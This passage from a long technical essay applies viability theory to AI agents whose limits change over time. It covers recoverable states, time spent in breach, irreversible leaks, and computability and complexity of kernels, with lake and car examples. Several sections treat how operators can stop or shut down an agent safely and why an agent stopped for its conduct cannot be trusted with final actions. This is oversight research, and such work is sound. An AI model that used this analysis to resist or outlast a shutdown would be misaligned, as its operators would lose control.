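In the table, getting back under the limit and getting back into the kernel happen at the same step, because the limit has stopped falling by then. Under another schedule, they can happen at different steps. If the limit is 80 records at steps 0 and 1 and 40 from step 2 on, an agent with 90 records is over by 10 at step 0 and exactly at the limit at step 1, so a log of breaches would show a recovery. But the kernel at step 1 includes only states with 50 records or fewer, so the agent is still outside it. At step 2 the agent holds 70 records and is over the limit by 30, and it doesn't enter the kernel until step 5.

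A lasting return therefore requires reaching the moving kernel V(t), not just K(t). Ecologists use a similar target. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* defines a property of a system as resilient if the system can regain and keep it. When the dynamics are partly random, the target is the set of states from which the system will probably keep the property for a long time, and resilience is measured by the highest achievable probability of reaching that set by a deadline.

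### The minimal time of crisis

The capture basin of the moving kernel settles whether an agent can return, but not how long it will spend in breach. For that, Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, introduced the *minimal time of crisis*, the least total time that an evolution from a given state must spend outside the constraint set. Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019), in *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, write it as an integral for a fixed set K. With a moving set it becomes

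θ(t₀, x) = inf over controls of ∫ from t₀ to ∞ of c(t) dt

where c(t) is 1 when the state is outside K(t) and 0 when it is inside. For the agent with 90 records, θ is three steps. It is zero for states in the kernel and infinite for states from which no course of action keeps the total time in breach finite. For an agent that acts in steps, θ is finite exactly when the agent can reach the moving kernel, because after its last step in breach it complies forever.

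Doyen and Saint-Pierre prove that finding θ is itself a viability problem, with one more dimension. The extra variable works like an allowance. Call it y, let it run down at rate 1 while the state is outside K and stay constant otherwise, and require that it never fall below zero. A state x with allowance y belongs to the kernel of this larger problem exactly when y is at least θ. An agent with 90 records and three steps of allowance is inside the larger kernel, and with two steps it is outside. So if an operator grants a fixed grace period, the same algorithms that compute who can stay also compute who can return in time. (Some control barrier functions build a deadline for recovery into the controller itself.)

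The course that spends the least time in breach can take longer than another to return to the kernel. Suppose an agent is over its storage quota. It can run a bulk purge, which takes three steps and frees no space until it ends, after which the agent complies forever. Or it can clear its temporary files, which leaves it over the quota for one step, under it for four while backups accumulate, and over it for one more while it removes them. The second course spends two steps in breach instead of three, but it takes six steps to reach the kernel and breaches the quota a second time on the way.

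In a classic predator-prey model, a manager controls the death rate of the predators to keep the number of prey above a threshold. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* computes and compares the strategy that minimises the time of crisis (the total time spent outside the constraint set K) and the one that reaches the viability kernel of K soonest. According to *Viability analysis and minimal time problems for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model*, the first strategy spends less time below the threshold from a large set of starting states. The two problems coincide when K is its own kernel, because the first return to K is then also a return to the kernel (Bayen, 2016). The first strategy suits an operator who wants to limit total exposure, and the second suits one who wants the incident closed.

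The best course is hard to find because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of K, and the usual methods of optimal control need smooth costs. Bayen and Pfeiffer handle this by rescaling the periods before and after each crossing to a fixed length, which makes the crossing time an ordinary variable to optimise. Their method requires the path to cross the edge a finite number of times and never graze it. This leaves out cases such as an agent that runs right at its quota, dipping over and under.

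### Restoration cost and the lake

A step spent one record over the limit adds as much to the time of crisis as a step spent a thousand over. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, allows other costs, provided that the cost is zero if the system never leaves K and infinite if it is outside K at the end of the period of interest. Martin defines the resilience of a state as the inverse of the lowest restoration cost after the worst jump that a given disturbance could cause. For example, suppose the storage limit has settled at 40 and a faulty import may add up to 30 records at once. An agent that holds 30 records could end up with 60 and need two steps to recover, so with time as the cost its resilience is 1/2. An agent that holds 10 could end up with at most 40, so its restoration cost is zero and its resilience is infinite.

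Martin applied the definition to a lake that receives phosphorus from the farms around it. Too much phosphorus turns the water murky. The model is

dP/dt = L − bP + rP^q/(m^q + P^q)
dL/dt = u, with |u| ≤ v

P is the phosphorus in the water and L is the yearly input from the farms. The lake loses phosphorus at a rate bP, and the sediment releases some back, very little when P is low and up to r when P is high. The manager controls only how fast L changes. The constraints are P ≤ Pmax, which keeps the lake clear, and Lmin ≤ L ≤ Lmax, which keeps the farms profitable and legal.

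The kernel's size depends on the levels at which phosphorus settles when inputs stay constant. All of K is viable if Pmax is above every such level for the largest input, and the kernel is empty if Pmax is below the lowest such level for the smallest input. Between these cases, the kernel is part of K and grows with v, the maximum rate at which inputs can fall. Its curved edge is the path along which inputs fall at that rate, just as full braking traces the edge of the car's kernel.

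Martin sets q = 8 and r = m = 1, and uses three values of b for three types of lake. With inputs between 0.1 and 1, these conditions give the following thresholds.

| Type of lake | b | Kernel is empty if Pmax is below | Kernel is all of K if Pmax is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 0.4 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Hysteretic | 0.8 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| Reversible | 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

For an irreversible lake with Pmax at 0.5, the kernel is part of K. If a regulator tightened Pmax to 0.2, the kernel would be empty and there would be no state to return to. The same would happen if Pmax stayed at 0.5 and the farms' minimum input rose from 0.1 to 0.2, because the lowest resting level would then be about 0.51. Two limits that are each reasonable can gradually change until no state satisfies both for long. This could also happen to an agent with a minimum workload and a maximum budget.

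Martin then looks at states that are still in K but bound to leave it, with Pmax at 0.5 and v at 0.1. In the hysteretic lake, every trajectory shown returns to the kernel, because the high resting level disappears once inputs fall below about 0.14 and the farms can cut them to 0.1. In the irreversible lake, most trajectories end at a high phosphorus level and stay there. With inputs already at 0.1, the lake cannot recover once phosphorus exceeds about 0.87. Banning inputs altogether would raise that threshold only to about 0.94.

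If the farms may never make a loss, the best policy is to cut inputs to Lmin as fast as possible and hold them there. If losses are allowed but penalised, the best policy is to cut inputs below Lmin for a while so that the lake clears sooner, and then raise them again. The temporary cut is deeper the more the manager cares about the lake relative to the farms. In this second case, the manager deliberately breaks the farms' constraint, which was satisfied, to repair the lake's. An operator has to make the same choice about an agent's limits, since a program that minimises the total penalty during recovery will break whichever limits carry the smallest penalties.

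Martin calls the minimal cost the most optimistic prediction because it assumes the best possible management. The model leaves out phosphorus stored in mud and soil, and its parameters are hard to estimate. The later *Lake eutrophication* adds phosphorus in the sediment as a third variable and allows for uncertainty in some parameters. The main restriction for drift is that the constraint set K is fixed. Martin notes that one can sometimes rewrite the dynamics so that a moving constraint becomes constant, and sets the other cases aside. Adding time as a state variable covers those cases when the schedule of changes to the constraint is known.

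### Which states need constant management

Two states in the kernel can differ in how much work it takes to stay there. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) distinguish the course a system follows without intervention from the courses that management makes possible. Their example is a boat on a river with sunny and dark stretches, whose crew can drift or row. In *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017; journal version 2021) express the resulting regions of state space in terms of viability kernels and capture basins so that a standard algorithm can compute them.

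| Region | Definition |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The default course stays in K forever |
| Glade | Management can reach a shelter without leaving K |
| Lake | Management can stay in K forever, or reach a shelter by leaving K for a time |
| Backwater | Management can stay in K forever but can never reach a shelter |
| Eddy | Management can return to K again and again, but never for good |
| Abyss | Management can return to K only a limited number of times |
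| Trench | Management can never return to K |

The shelter is the viability kernel of K when the default control is the only one available. The shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together make up the ordinary kernel. From some states outside it, management can still reach a shelter or a backwater, but only after a breach. If the default for the record-holding agent is to do nothing, then at step 0 the agent is in a shelter if it holds up to 40 records and in a glade if it holds 41 to 70. If it holds 90, it can still reach the shelter, but only after the breach at steps 2 to 4.

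These regions depend on whether the system can reach a target, not on when it does. Kittel and colleagues can therefore rescale time so that the system moves at nearly the same speed everywhere, which makes the computation more accurate and leaves the regions unchanged. An operator who needs to know how long a breach will last must also compute the time of crisis. The two measures differ greatly in an eddy, where every breach ends but the total time in breach is infinite.

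Kittel and colleagues tried the method on a small model of the world economy with three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. K requires excess carbon below 345 gigatonnes and output above 40 trillion dollars a year. Policymakers can slow basic growth from 3% to 1.5% a year or halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuel. The estimated present state, with 240 gigatonnes of excess carbon and output of 70 trillion dollars a year, is in a lake that the economy will soon drift out of. Policymakers could stay within both limits by holding growth down forever, or they could push the energy transition, temporarily break a limit, and end in a shelter where no further policy is necessary.

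This result depends on the resolution of the grid, and a separate analysis of the same model by reinforcement learning contradicts it. That analysis put the present state in a glade, from which the economy can reach the shelter without any breach. A small change in the available controls can matter just as much. If the slowest growth that policymakers can impose rises above about 2.95% a year, the backwater becomes an eddy, where the economy can only move in and out of K.

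### Breaches that can't be undone

The irreversible lake stays murky because of its dynamics, and a new way of removing phosphorus could in principle restore it. Other breaches are permanent because the constraint is about the past. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, no later action can change the fact that the stranger saw it. To represent this, the state needs a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the leak happens and never changes back, and K contains only states where the flag is 0. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) treats failure the same way, as a set the system can enter but never leave. After a leak, the time of crisis is infinite and the capture basin of K contains no state with the flag at 1, so all protection has to come beforehand. If an agent has queued an email with the list attached and can't recall it, nothing has leaked yet, but the agent is already outside the kernel.

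In a model with a permanent flag, every action has the same infinite cost once the flag is 1, so the agent has no reason to limit the damage. Splitting the constraint into a part that can be restored and a part that can't fixes this. An agent that leaks a password can't restore secrecy, but it can change the password, which again satisfies the constraint "no outsider holds a working password". Whether a breach counts as recoverable therefore depends partly on how the rule is worded. The record-holding agent, for example, is back under its limit at step 5, but it will never again satisfy a rule that it must never have exceeded the limit.

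Deleted data may be recoverable for a while. Suppose a backup expires after 30 days and a restore takes two. The agent can recover the data only if it starts the restore within the first 28 days, although nothing visible changes on day 28. The model's state has to include the age of the backup, because otherwise the model won't represent the deadline for repairing the breach.

### Stopping as a target

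When an agent's state is in doubt, an obvious fallback is to stop it. In the terms of Heitzig and colleagues, stopping switches to a default course on which the agent does nothing more and its surroundings carry on. Stopping is safe in itself only in a shelter. If an operator stops the record-holding agent at step 0, when it has 65 records, it complies until the limit falls to 60 at step 2, and is then in breach until someone else deletes the records. It would have complied forever if it had kept running. An agent that started with 90 records can safely stop at step 5, but stopping at step 3 leaves it 20 records over the limit.

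Stopping is also unsafe for a moving car if it means cutting the engine without braking, because the car rolls into the wall. The car has to brake first, which it can do from every state in its viability kernel. If the wall is moving toward the car, even a parked car is unsafe. Drift in the constraints can therefore make a fallback state unsafe even if it was safe when the engineers chose it.

During a task, an agent may pass through states where it shouldn't stop. For example, an agent replacing the access key of a running service locks the service out if it revokes the old key and stops before installing the new one. If it installs the new key first and then stops, the service keeps working, but the old key is still valid when it shouldn't be. The order therefore determines which constraint a sudden stop will break. An orderly shutdown instead takes the agent to a shelter without breaking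 a constraint on the way, so it is possible exactly from the states in the capture basin of the shelter within K. An operator who must be able to stop the agent within two steps can use only the part of the basin that is two steps or fewer from a shelter, and any delay before the stop order takes effect uses up some of those steps.

An agent in a backwater cannot be shut down in an orderly way. An agent that has to renew a security certificate every month can keep a website within its constraints indefinitely, but the certificate will eventually lapse once the agent stops. The operator can change this by arranging for a person or another program to take over the renewals, which makes them part of the default course and turns the backwater into a shelter. In the case of the half-finished key replacement, the operator could let the agent revoke the old key as its last action after the stop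 order. That makes the stop safe only if the agent can be trusted to do it, which is a poor assumption if the agent was stopped because of its conduct.

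## Proofs about what can be computed

The kernels of the car and the record-holding agent can each be written as a one-line formula. Most systems' kernels can't, so a program has to find the recoverable states. It can find them exactly by running the removal procedure on a finite list of states and transitions. But if its input is measurements of braking power or deletion speed, it never has an exact description of the system, and there are states it can't classify however long it runs.

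### Computing with approximations

A car's braking power is a real number with infinitely many digits, so a program can only receive it as a series of ever narrower intervals. Suppose the program receives a safety margin x this way and must determine whether x is positive. If x is 0.003, the intervals will eventually lie entirely above zero, and the program can stop and answer yes. If x is exactly zero, every interval contains both positive and negative numbers, so the program never stops.

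*On the Computability of Reachable and Invariant Sets* (Collins, 2005) extends this to sets and dynamics. A program can receive a closed set as a growing list of boxes outside it, and an open set as a growing list of boxes inside it. It receives the dynamics as a list of facts such as "from every state in box I, some control leads into box J". The program runs forever and writes its result as another list of boxes. A set is *semicomputable* from outside if some program eventually excludes every state that isn't in it, and from inside if some program eventually includes every state that is.

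A program has read only a finite part of its input when it writes each line of output. That part is also consistent with every system close enough to the true one, so the line must be correct for all of them. No program can therefore compute a result that jumps under arbitrarily small changes to the input.

### Confirming loss, and confirming safety with slack

Collins proves that, for a closed and bounded constraint set, a program can approximate the viability kernel from outside by running the removal procedure on boxes instead of single states. The procedure removes each state outside the kernel after a finite number of rounds and with a positive margin, so a sufficiently accurate approximation also excludes it.

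Collins uses a system with no controls to show that the kernel can't in general be approximated from inside. The state x becomes 2x at each step, and K is the interval from 0 to 1. Every positive state doubles until it exceeds 1, so the kernel is {0}. Suppose the true rule is instead 2x + 0.001. A system that starts at 0 moves to 0.001, 0.003, 0.007 and leaves K at the tenth step, when it reaches 1.023. From any other state in K it leaves at least as soon, so the kernel is empty. If the rule is 2x − 0.001, the kernel is {0.001}. A program given the rule only to within 0.001 can't tell these cases apart, and measuring the rule more precisely leaves the same problem at a smaller scale.

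Collins's own proof makes a more drastic change, replacing K with a finite set of rational points and the rule with a nearby one that sends rational numbers to irrational ones, so no point remains in the set after one step. The argument applies to any closed and bounded K, because finite sets of this kind come arbitrarily close to it. A program therefore needs a description of K from the inside to confirm safety.

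If K is the interval from −1 to 1, the kernel of the doubling rule is again {0}, but it stays nonempty under small continuous errors in the rule. Any nearby continuous rule still sends 1 to a number above 1 and −1 to a number below −1, so it must send some state between them to itself, and that state is viable. Under 2x + 0.001, that state is −0.001. So a program can establish that a safe state exists, but it can't certify any particular state, because a small error can move the safe one. An operator therefore can't use this result to check whether the agent's current state is safe.

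The states that a program can certify form the *robust viability kernel*. A set is robustly viable if, from each of its states and each point on its edge, some control leads into the set's interior, so that a small error in where the system lands doesn't take it outside. The robust kernel is the union of all closed and bounded robustly viable sets that fit inside K without touching its edge. It is empty in both doubling examples, because {0} has no interior and, in any other candidate set, the state farthest from zero doubles and leaves the set.

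*Optimal semicomputable approximations to reachable and invariant sets* (Collins, 2006) proves that a program can approximate the robust kernel from inside and that no program can do better. When a program declares a state safe, it has read only finitely many facts about the system, and many slightly different systems fit those facts. The state must therefore be viable in all of them, and the robust kernel contains exactly the states that meet this condition. The result covers every possible method that works from approximations and never wrongly calls a state safe.

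Suppose an engineer knows the braking power of the car travelling at 20 m/s only to within one per cent, so it lies between 4.95 and 5.05 m/s². The stopping distance is then between 39.6 and 40.4 metres. A program can confirm that the car cannot stop in time with 39 metres of road left, and that it can with 41 metres. Between 39.6 and 40.4 metres, the program cannot decide without a better measurement. If the true braking power is exactly 5 m/s² and exactly 40 metres remain, the car is in the kernel, but no measurement can confirm it.

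The record-holding agent is in the same position if it measures its data in gigabytes and its deletion speed is only approximately 10 gigabytes per step. If it starts with 70 gigabytes and deletes 9.99 per step, it still has 40.03 when the limit reaches 40. A program can certify 69 gigabytes as recoverable, but not 70. The program misses only a tiny part of the recoverable set, and an operator can avoid the problem by staying slightly inside the boundary. That isn't possible in the doubling examples, because the recoverable set there has no interior.

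### Slack along the whole route

A state can be far from every limit and still be impossible to certify. Collins's 2005 paper studies the rule

f(x) = ε + x + x² − 9x⁴

starting from x = −0.25. If ε is zero, the state creeps up towards 0 and never passes it. If ε is even slightly positive, the state squeezes past 0 and goes on to about 1/3. Suppose the constraint is −0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.2. With ε = 0, the starting state is viable and the system never comes within 0.2 of the upper limit or within 0.05 of the lower one. But with ε = 0.0001, it breaks the upper limit after roughly 300 steps. A program that knows ε only approximately can't certify the starting state, and a simulation of 200 steps would show nothing wrong in either case.

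Fitzsimmons and Liu, in *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems*, show how demanding it is to rule out such jumps everywhere. They require that, from every starting state, the set of reachable states stays essentially the same under arbitrarily small errors at each step. In a closed, bounded and connected space, a system without controls that meets this condition can't have any unstable resting point or cycle. Repeatedly squaring a number between 0 and 1 fails the condition, because 1 is an unstable resting point. They were looking for a condition that engineers could check in practice, but report that they didn't find one. Their result is about reachable sets, and certifying one state of one agent requires much less than robustness from every state. Still, it makes it unlikely that engineers can assume computability for a whole system without further analysis.

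The asymmetry is reversed for the second sense of recoverable, able to return. If a route leads from the current state into an open target and stays inside open limits on the way, a program that searches through finite routes will eventually find it. If there is no such route, the search may go on forever. So a program can confirm that an agent can return, but it can't in general confirm that return is impossible. For a lasting return, the target should be a kernel, and a program can fill in only the robust part of the kernel from inside. It can therefore certify that the agent can reach the robust kernel by a route with slack.

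Collins notes that the negative results assume the program has only approximations. If it receives an exact description, such as polynomials with rational coefficients, it may be able to find the kernel exactly. For the formula 2x and the interval from 0 to 1, this takes one line of algebra. Collins warns, however, that an exact answer to a problem without slack may have no physical meaning, since no real system follows the formula exactly. The possibility of an exact description matters more for a software agent than for a car, because some of the agent's constraints are exact, such as a budget of 100 dollars or a permission that is either present or absent. Other quantities, such as the time a deletion takes, have to be measured and are therefore approximate.

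### A schedule that no program can predict

When constraints drift, even exact rules may not be enough. Suppose an agent has one state and one action, waiting, and let P be any computer program started at step 0. The constraint set K(t) contains the agent's state as long as P is still running at step t, and becomes empty at the step when P halts, if it ever does.

The agent is viable exactly if P never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every P, whether P halts, so no program can decide viability for every schedule of this kind. The difficulty comes entirely from the infinite future, since the agent has no choices to make, nothing is approximate, and anyone can find the constraint at step t by running P for t steps. If P does halt, a monitor can still confirm the failure by running P until it stops. In that respect the example matches Collins's theorem on approximation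 from outside.

The problem goes away if the agent can reach a state that satisfies every limit that could ever apply. Suppose the record limit stays at 100 until P halts, then falls by 20 per step to 40 and stays there. An agent with 100 records that deletes 10 per step holds 40 after six steps and is safe from then on, whatever P does. A program can check whether the agent gets that far by running P for just six steps. An operator who can't predict future rules can therefore avoid the undecidable question by keeping such a state within the agent's reach. Bounding the speed of drift wouldn't be enough by itself, since the constraint set could begin to shrink when P halts and take a hundred steps to vanish.

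### Finite states and a repeating schedule

If the agent has finitely many states and the constraints repeat with a known period, everything is decidable and usually takes little computation. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) computes kernels for a small simulated agent by the removal procedure and notes that it needs at most as many rounds as there are states, because every round except the last removes at least one. A lemma about the underlying fixed point, checked in the proof assistant Lean, supports the method. Tsiokos keeps a state only if the agent has the resources to take some action whose possible outcomes, however improbable, all lie in the set.

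A program can avoid rescanning all the states in every round by keeping, for each state, a count of the successors that are still in the set. When it removes a state, it lowers the counts of that state's predecessors by one, and it removes any state whose count reaches zero. It handles each transition once, so for a system without disturbances the running time is proportional to the number of transitions. For a schedule with period p, the program makes one copy of each state for every step of the period, so the running time is proportional to p times the number of transitions.

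In a version of the six-state computing agent where each step lasts a day, a locked account is no longer acceptable, and at weekends the only acceptable state is A, with no jobs running. There are ten transitions, so the program has at most 70 to handle for the week. State A is viable every day, B (one job running) from Monday to Friday, and C (several jobs running) from Monday to Thursday. C is not viable on Friday because the agent can't close all its jobs in one day, although the frozen-time kernel for Friday still contains C.

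### Systems with short descriptions and many states

Linear time is less useful when the list of transitions is too long to write down. An agent with 40 independent permissions and flags has 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion, although its rules may fit on a page. Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems against the length of the description. Here the description is n yes-or-no variables, a short program that computes the next state, and another that checks the constraints.

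Without an opponent, deciding whether a state is in the kernel is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. This problem belongs to PSPACE because a program can guess a course of action one step at a time while storing only the current state and a step counter. If the course stays in K for 2ⁿ steps, it must have visited some state twice, and the agent can repeat the loop between the two visits forever. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a program can avoid the guessing by using roughly the square of the memory.

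Deciding whether a state is viable is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a computation with limited memory can be treated as a system. The system's state is the content of the memory, and a step counter ensures that the computation ends. The system rests forever if the computation accepts and enters an unacceptable state if it rejects, so the starting state is viable exactly if the computation accepts. This system has no choices, so the problem is hard even when each state allows only one action.

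When the agent faces an opponent, which may represent other users or disturbances, deciding whether the state lies in the discriminating kernel is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in time exponential in a polynomial of the description's length. One good course of action is no longer enough, because the agent needs a response to everything the opponent might do. Running the removal procedure on all 2ⁿ states finds the answer in exponential time. For the lower bound, the agent and the opponent take turns choosing the steps of a computation with limited memory, one trying to make it accept and the other trying to make it reject. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved that such two-sided computations can solve every problem in EXPTIME.

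Schedules don't change either class as long as they also have a short description. A clock that repeats after 2ᵏ steps adds only k variables to the state.

PSPACE-completeness means that a polynomial-time algorithm for kernels would yield one for every problem in PSPACE, but it doesn't prove that no such algorithm exists. EXPTIME-completeness does prove this, because the time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm. So no algorithm computes discriminating kernels in polynomial time for every short description. The theorem's proof constructs a problem about what programs do when they run on their own text, and any program that solved it too quickly would contradict its own answer.

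Many proofs of such bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that checking whether a logical formula has a solution takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October 2026, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a deterministic algorithm for formulas whose clauses have three parts each, and a Lean formalisation confirms the result. Arguing that kernels take exponential time because 3-SAT does therefore no longer works. The EXPTIME bound still holds because it relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which doesn't depend on the difficulty of 3-SAT, and it would hold even if 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm.

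These results all describe the worst case. The record-holding agent could have billions of possible record counts, and its kernel could still be described by a single number, because fewer records are always better. The people who design an agent's rules have some influence over whether its kernel is this simple.

### Saint-Pierre's grid algorithm

Patrick Saint-Pierre published the standard method for systems with continuous states in 1994. It replaces continuous motion with short time steps and the space of states with a grid of points, then runs the removal procedure on the grid. The true successor of a grid point usually falls between grid points, so the algorithm slightly enlarges the set of successors. It keeps a grid point if the enlarged set contains a grid point that has not been removed. The result converges to the true kernel as the time steps and the grid spacing shrink, provided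 the spacing shrinks faster.

At any finite spacing, however, the algorithm can classify unsafe states as safe. Suppose a log file grows by 0.4 gigabytes per step, the agent can't delete it, and the limit is 100 gigabytes. The true kernel is empty. On a grid of whole gigabytes, 50 grows to 50.4, which rounds back to 50. The program therefore treats the file as able to stay at 50 gigabytes forever, and it classifies every state up to the limit as viable. The enlargement is meant to keep every viable state, but it also admits moves that the system can't make. A grid of 0.1 gigabytes with the same rounding would detect the growth. If the time steps also became ten times shorter, the growth per step would again be less than half a cell, which is why the spacing has to shrink faster than the time step.

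Experts describe the guarantees differently. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that at a finite resolution the computed kernel may neither contain the true one nor lie inside it. Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations*, says that grid-based viability algorithms can guarantee an inner approximation but need a finer grid to do so. The disagreement may depend on how a program treats successors between grid points. If it requires every nearby grid point to be in the set, instead of just one, it gets the log file example right. From 100 gigabytes the file may move to 101, so the program removes 100, then 99, and so on down to zero. An operator given a kernel from a grid program should ask which rule the program used.

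The other weakness is the amount of computation a grid requires. With 100 points per dimension, a grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 trillion in seven. *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* (Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues, 2012) puts the practical limit at three or four dimensions.

### Ellipsoids and the anaesthesia example

Kaynama and colleagues work without the grid. They start from a slightly shrunken copy of K and repeatedly compute the states that can reach the current set after one time step, keeping only those in the shrunken copy. The shrinking ensures that the system also stays in K between steps. If the system moves no faster than M while in K and the longest step lasts δ, it can travel at most Mδ between two checks. It therefore stays in K throughout if it is at least Mδ from the edge at each check. If the constraints move, each round would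 use K(t) at that time, and the margin would also have to cover how far the edge can move during the step.

To make the calculation fast in many dimensions, Kaynama and colleagues represent sets by ellipsoids, which need only a centre and a matrix. The overlap of two ellipsoids usually isn't an ellipsoid, so the program replaces it with the largest one that fits inside. This leaves out some viable states but never adds one that isn't viable. The program repeats the calculation for several directions to cover different parts of the kernel, then takes the union of the results. They prove that every state in this union can satisfy the constraints until the chosen deadline.

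The loss was first tested on a body moving along a line with limited acceleration, where a grid could supply a reference. The result disagreed with the reference at 8.7% of the grid points with 13 time steps in one second, and at 2.4% with 377 steps. The second test was to compute which states allow a Boeing 747 to stay within its flight envelope for two seconds. This four-dimensional calculation took about 10 minutes, compared with 5.4 hours on a grid with 45 points per dimension.

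The third example is about rocuronium, a drug that relaxes a patient's muscles during surgery. The state has seven dimensions. The first measures how far the drug's effect is from its target, the next five describe how the body is still responding to earlier doses, and the last is a constant that holds the target. The control is the infusion rate, which the pump can vary only within limits. With one decision every 20 seconds, a 30-minute operation takes 90 steps. In 986 seconds, the program found states from which some infusion schedule keeps the effect in its permitted range for the whole operation. A grid with 45 points per dimension would have had about 370 billion points.

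The guarantee covers 30 minutes and a linear model that the research group had fitted to data from more than 80 patients, so it holds for a real patient only to the extent that the model describes that patient. Kaynama and colleagues also had to bound the five response variables by an ellipsoid based on typical values. Of the 30 directions they tried, 15 produced an empty set. Nobody could compute the true kernel in seven dimensions for comparison, so the share of safe states that the method missed is unknown. They warn that the method may leave out too many safe states over long horizons, because it loses more each time it replaces an overlap with a smaller ellipsoid.

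Mitchell compares this method with a related one that builds the kernel from points on its boundary, called support vectors. By his estimates, the computation required grows with the cube of the number of dimensions for the ellipsoidal method and with the square for the support-vector method. The support-vector method is also more accurate, and its inventors ran it on a heat equation with 20 dimensions. But it works only in discrete time, can't yet handle an opponent, and doesn't supply a control rule. Both methods avoid using a grid, but they require linear dynamics. This is a serious limitation for software, where an action such as revoking a key switches the system abruptly from one behaviour to another.

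### Intervals and two-sided bounds

Interval methods can handle nonlinear dynamics, but they are slower. They divide the state space into boxes and, for each box and action, compute a box that contains every possible successor. A box counts as safe only if, for some action, all the boxes that the successors might enter are also safe. If a box fails the test, the program splits it and tries again, until the pieces reach a minimum size. ROCS 2.0, a toolbox that uses interval methods, never certifies an unsafe state as safe. Under suitable assumptions, its methods are also robustly complete, meaning they find a controller whenever the problem has a solution with some slack and the resolution is fine enough. Collins's theorem implies that no algorithm can guarantee much more.

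Monnet and colleagues showed that the capture basin of a target inside the kernel also lies inside the kernel. This suggests another way to use such methods, in which a program first proves that a small set is viable, such as the neighbourhood of a stable resting point, and then enlarges it by adding states that can certainly reach it.

Tabbara and colleagues mainly study the capture basin, which they call the reach-avoid set. Like Fisac and colleagues, they give each state a value, though here a positive value means success. For each grid cell, their program computes a lower bound on the value by assuming the worst successor that the cell's size allows, and an upper bound by assuming the best. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the cell can reach the target safely. If the upper bound is zero or negative, no state in the cell can. The program splits the remaining cells and repeats.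 Proving that no state in a cell can succeed requires either a finite list of controls or an extra margin for the controls between those the program tried, because an untried control might have worked.

The same method applies to staying within constraints forever if the formula for the value is changed. It then computes inner and outer approximations of the viability kernel and marks any cell it can't classify as undecided. The reach-avoid experiments ran on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory.

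| System | Dimensions | Share of states classified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (no control) | 2 | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
| Body moving in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 11.5% | 64 s |

The five-dimensional run stopped early because the next refinement did not fit in memory. On a simple three-dimensional car model, the method took under 3 seconds and certified more of the capture basin than ROCS 2.0 did at either a coarse setting, which took 18 seconds, or a fine one, which took 1,443 seconds. A conventional solver took 8,046 seconds and provided no guarantee, though it solved a continuous-time version of the problem.

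Tabbara and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the unclassified cells are those with little slack. In the limit of many iterations, any state in these cells has a value of magnitude at most 2Lε/(1 − γ), where L limits how sharply the safety and target functions vary, ε is half the width of a cell and γ is a discount factor. The bound is weak at practical resolutions. With the car experiment's settings, it would be about 1.85, while the values in that problem only range from −1.3 to 0.5. The method did far better than this in practice, but the bound is too loose to be useful for choosing a grid.

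The guarantees also apply to a system that moves in steps. The car's steps last 0.3 seconds, and the constraint is guaranteed only at the end of each, so a certified car could still clip the edge of the obstacle between steps. The experiments computed each step by ordinary numerical integration. Tabbara and colleagues note that validated solvers could bound the error of this integration. A strict guarantee for the physical car would need both that bound and a margin like Mδ. Neural networks can approximate such value functions in more dimensions, but generally without a guarantee.

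### When the constraints change after the computation

All of these programs compute a kernel for the constraints they were given, but some of their verdicts may still be usable if the constraints change. Stricter constraints can't enlarge the kernel, so any state confirmed as lost remains lost, but a state certified as safe may no longer be safe. If the constraints are loosened instead, safe states remain safe and lost states may become recoverable. If one limit tightens and another loosens, for example when an operator cuts an agent's budget but extends its storage, neither kind of verdict carries over automatically.

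Recomputing takes time, and the agent keeps acting or drifting meanwhile. A calculation like the one for the anaesthesia example takes 16 minutes, which is too long if a limit can change every five minutes. The alternative is to make the limit part of the state and treat its movement as an opponent's move, so that one discriminating kernel covers every level the limit might take. On a grid with 100 points per dimension, the extra dimension multiplies the work by 100. For the ellipsoidal method, Mitchell's estimate implies that going from seven dimensions to eight would increase the computation by about half, provided that the dynamics are linear and the limit's maximum rate of change is known.

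## Control barrier functions compared with viability kernels

Taking 16 minutes to compute a new kernel is too slow for a controller that picks a new action a hundred times a second. Engineers who build such controllers often use a *control barrier function* (CBF), a formula that the controller needs to evaluate only at the current state.

Let h be a continuously differentiable function of the state, and let C be the set of states where h(s) ≥ 0. Then h is a CBF if at every state of C some available control u satisfies

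∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under u. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, most often α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ. With this choice, h can fall no faster than exponential decay at rate γ, and it cannot fall where it is zero.

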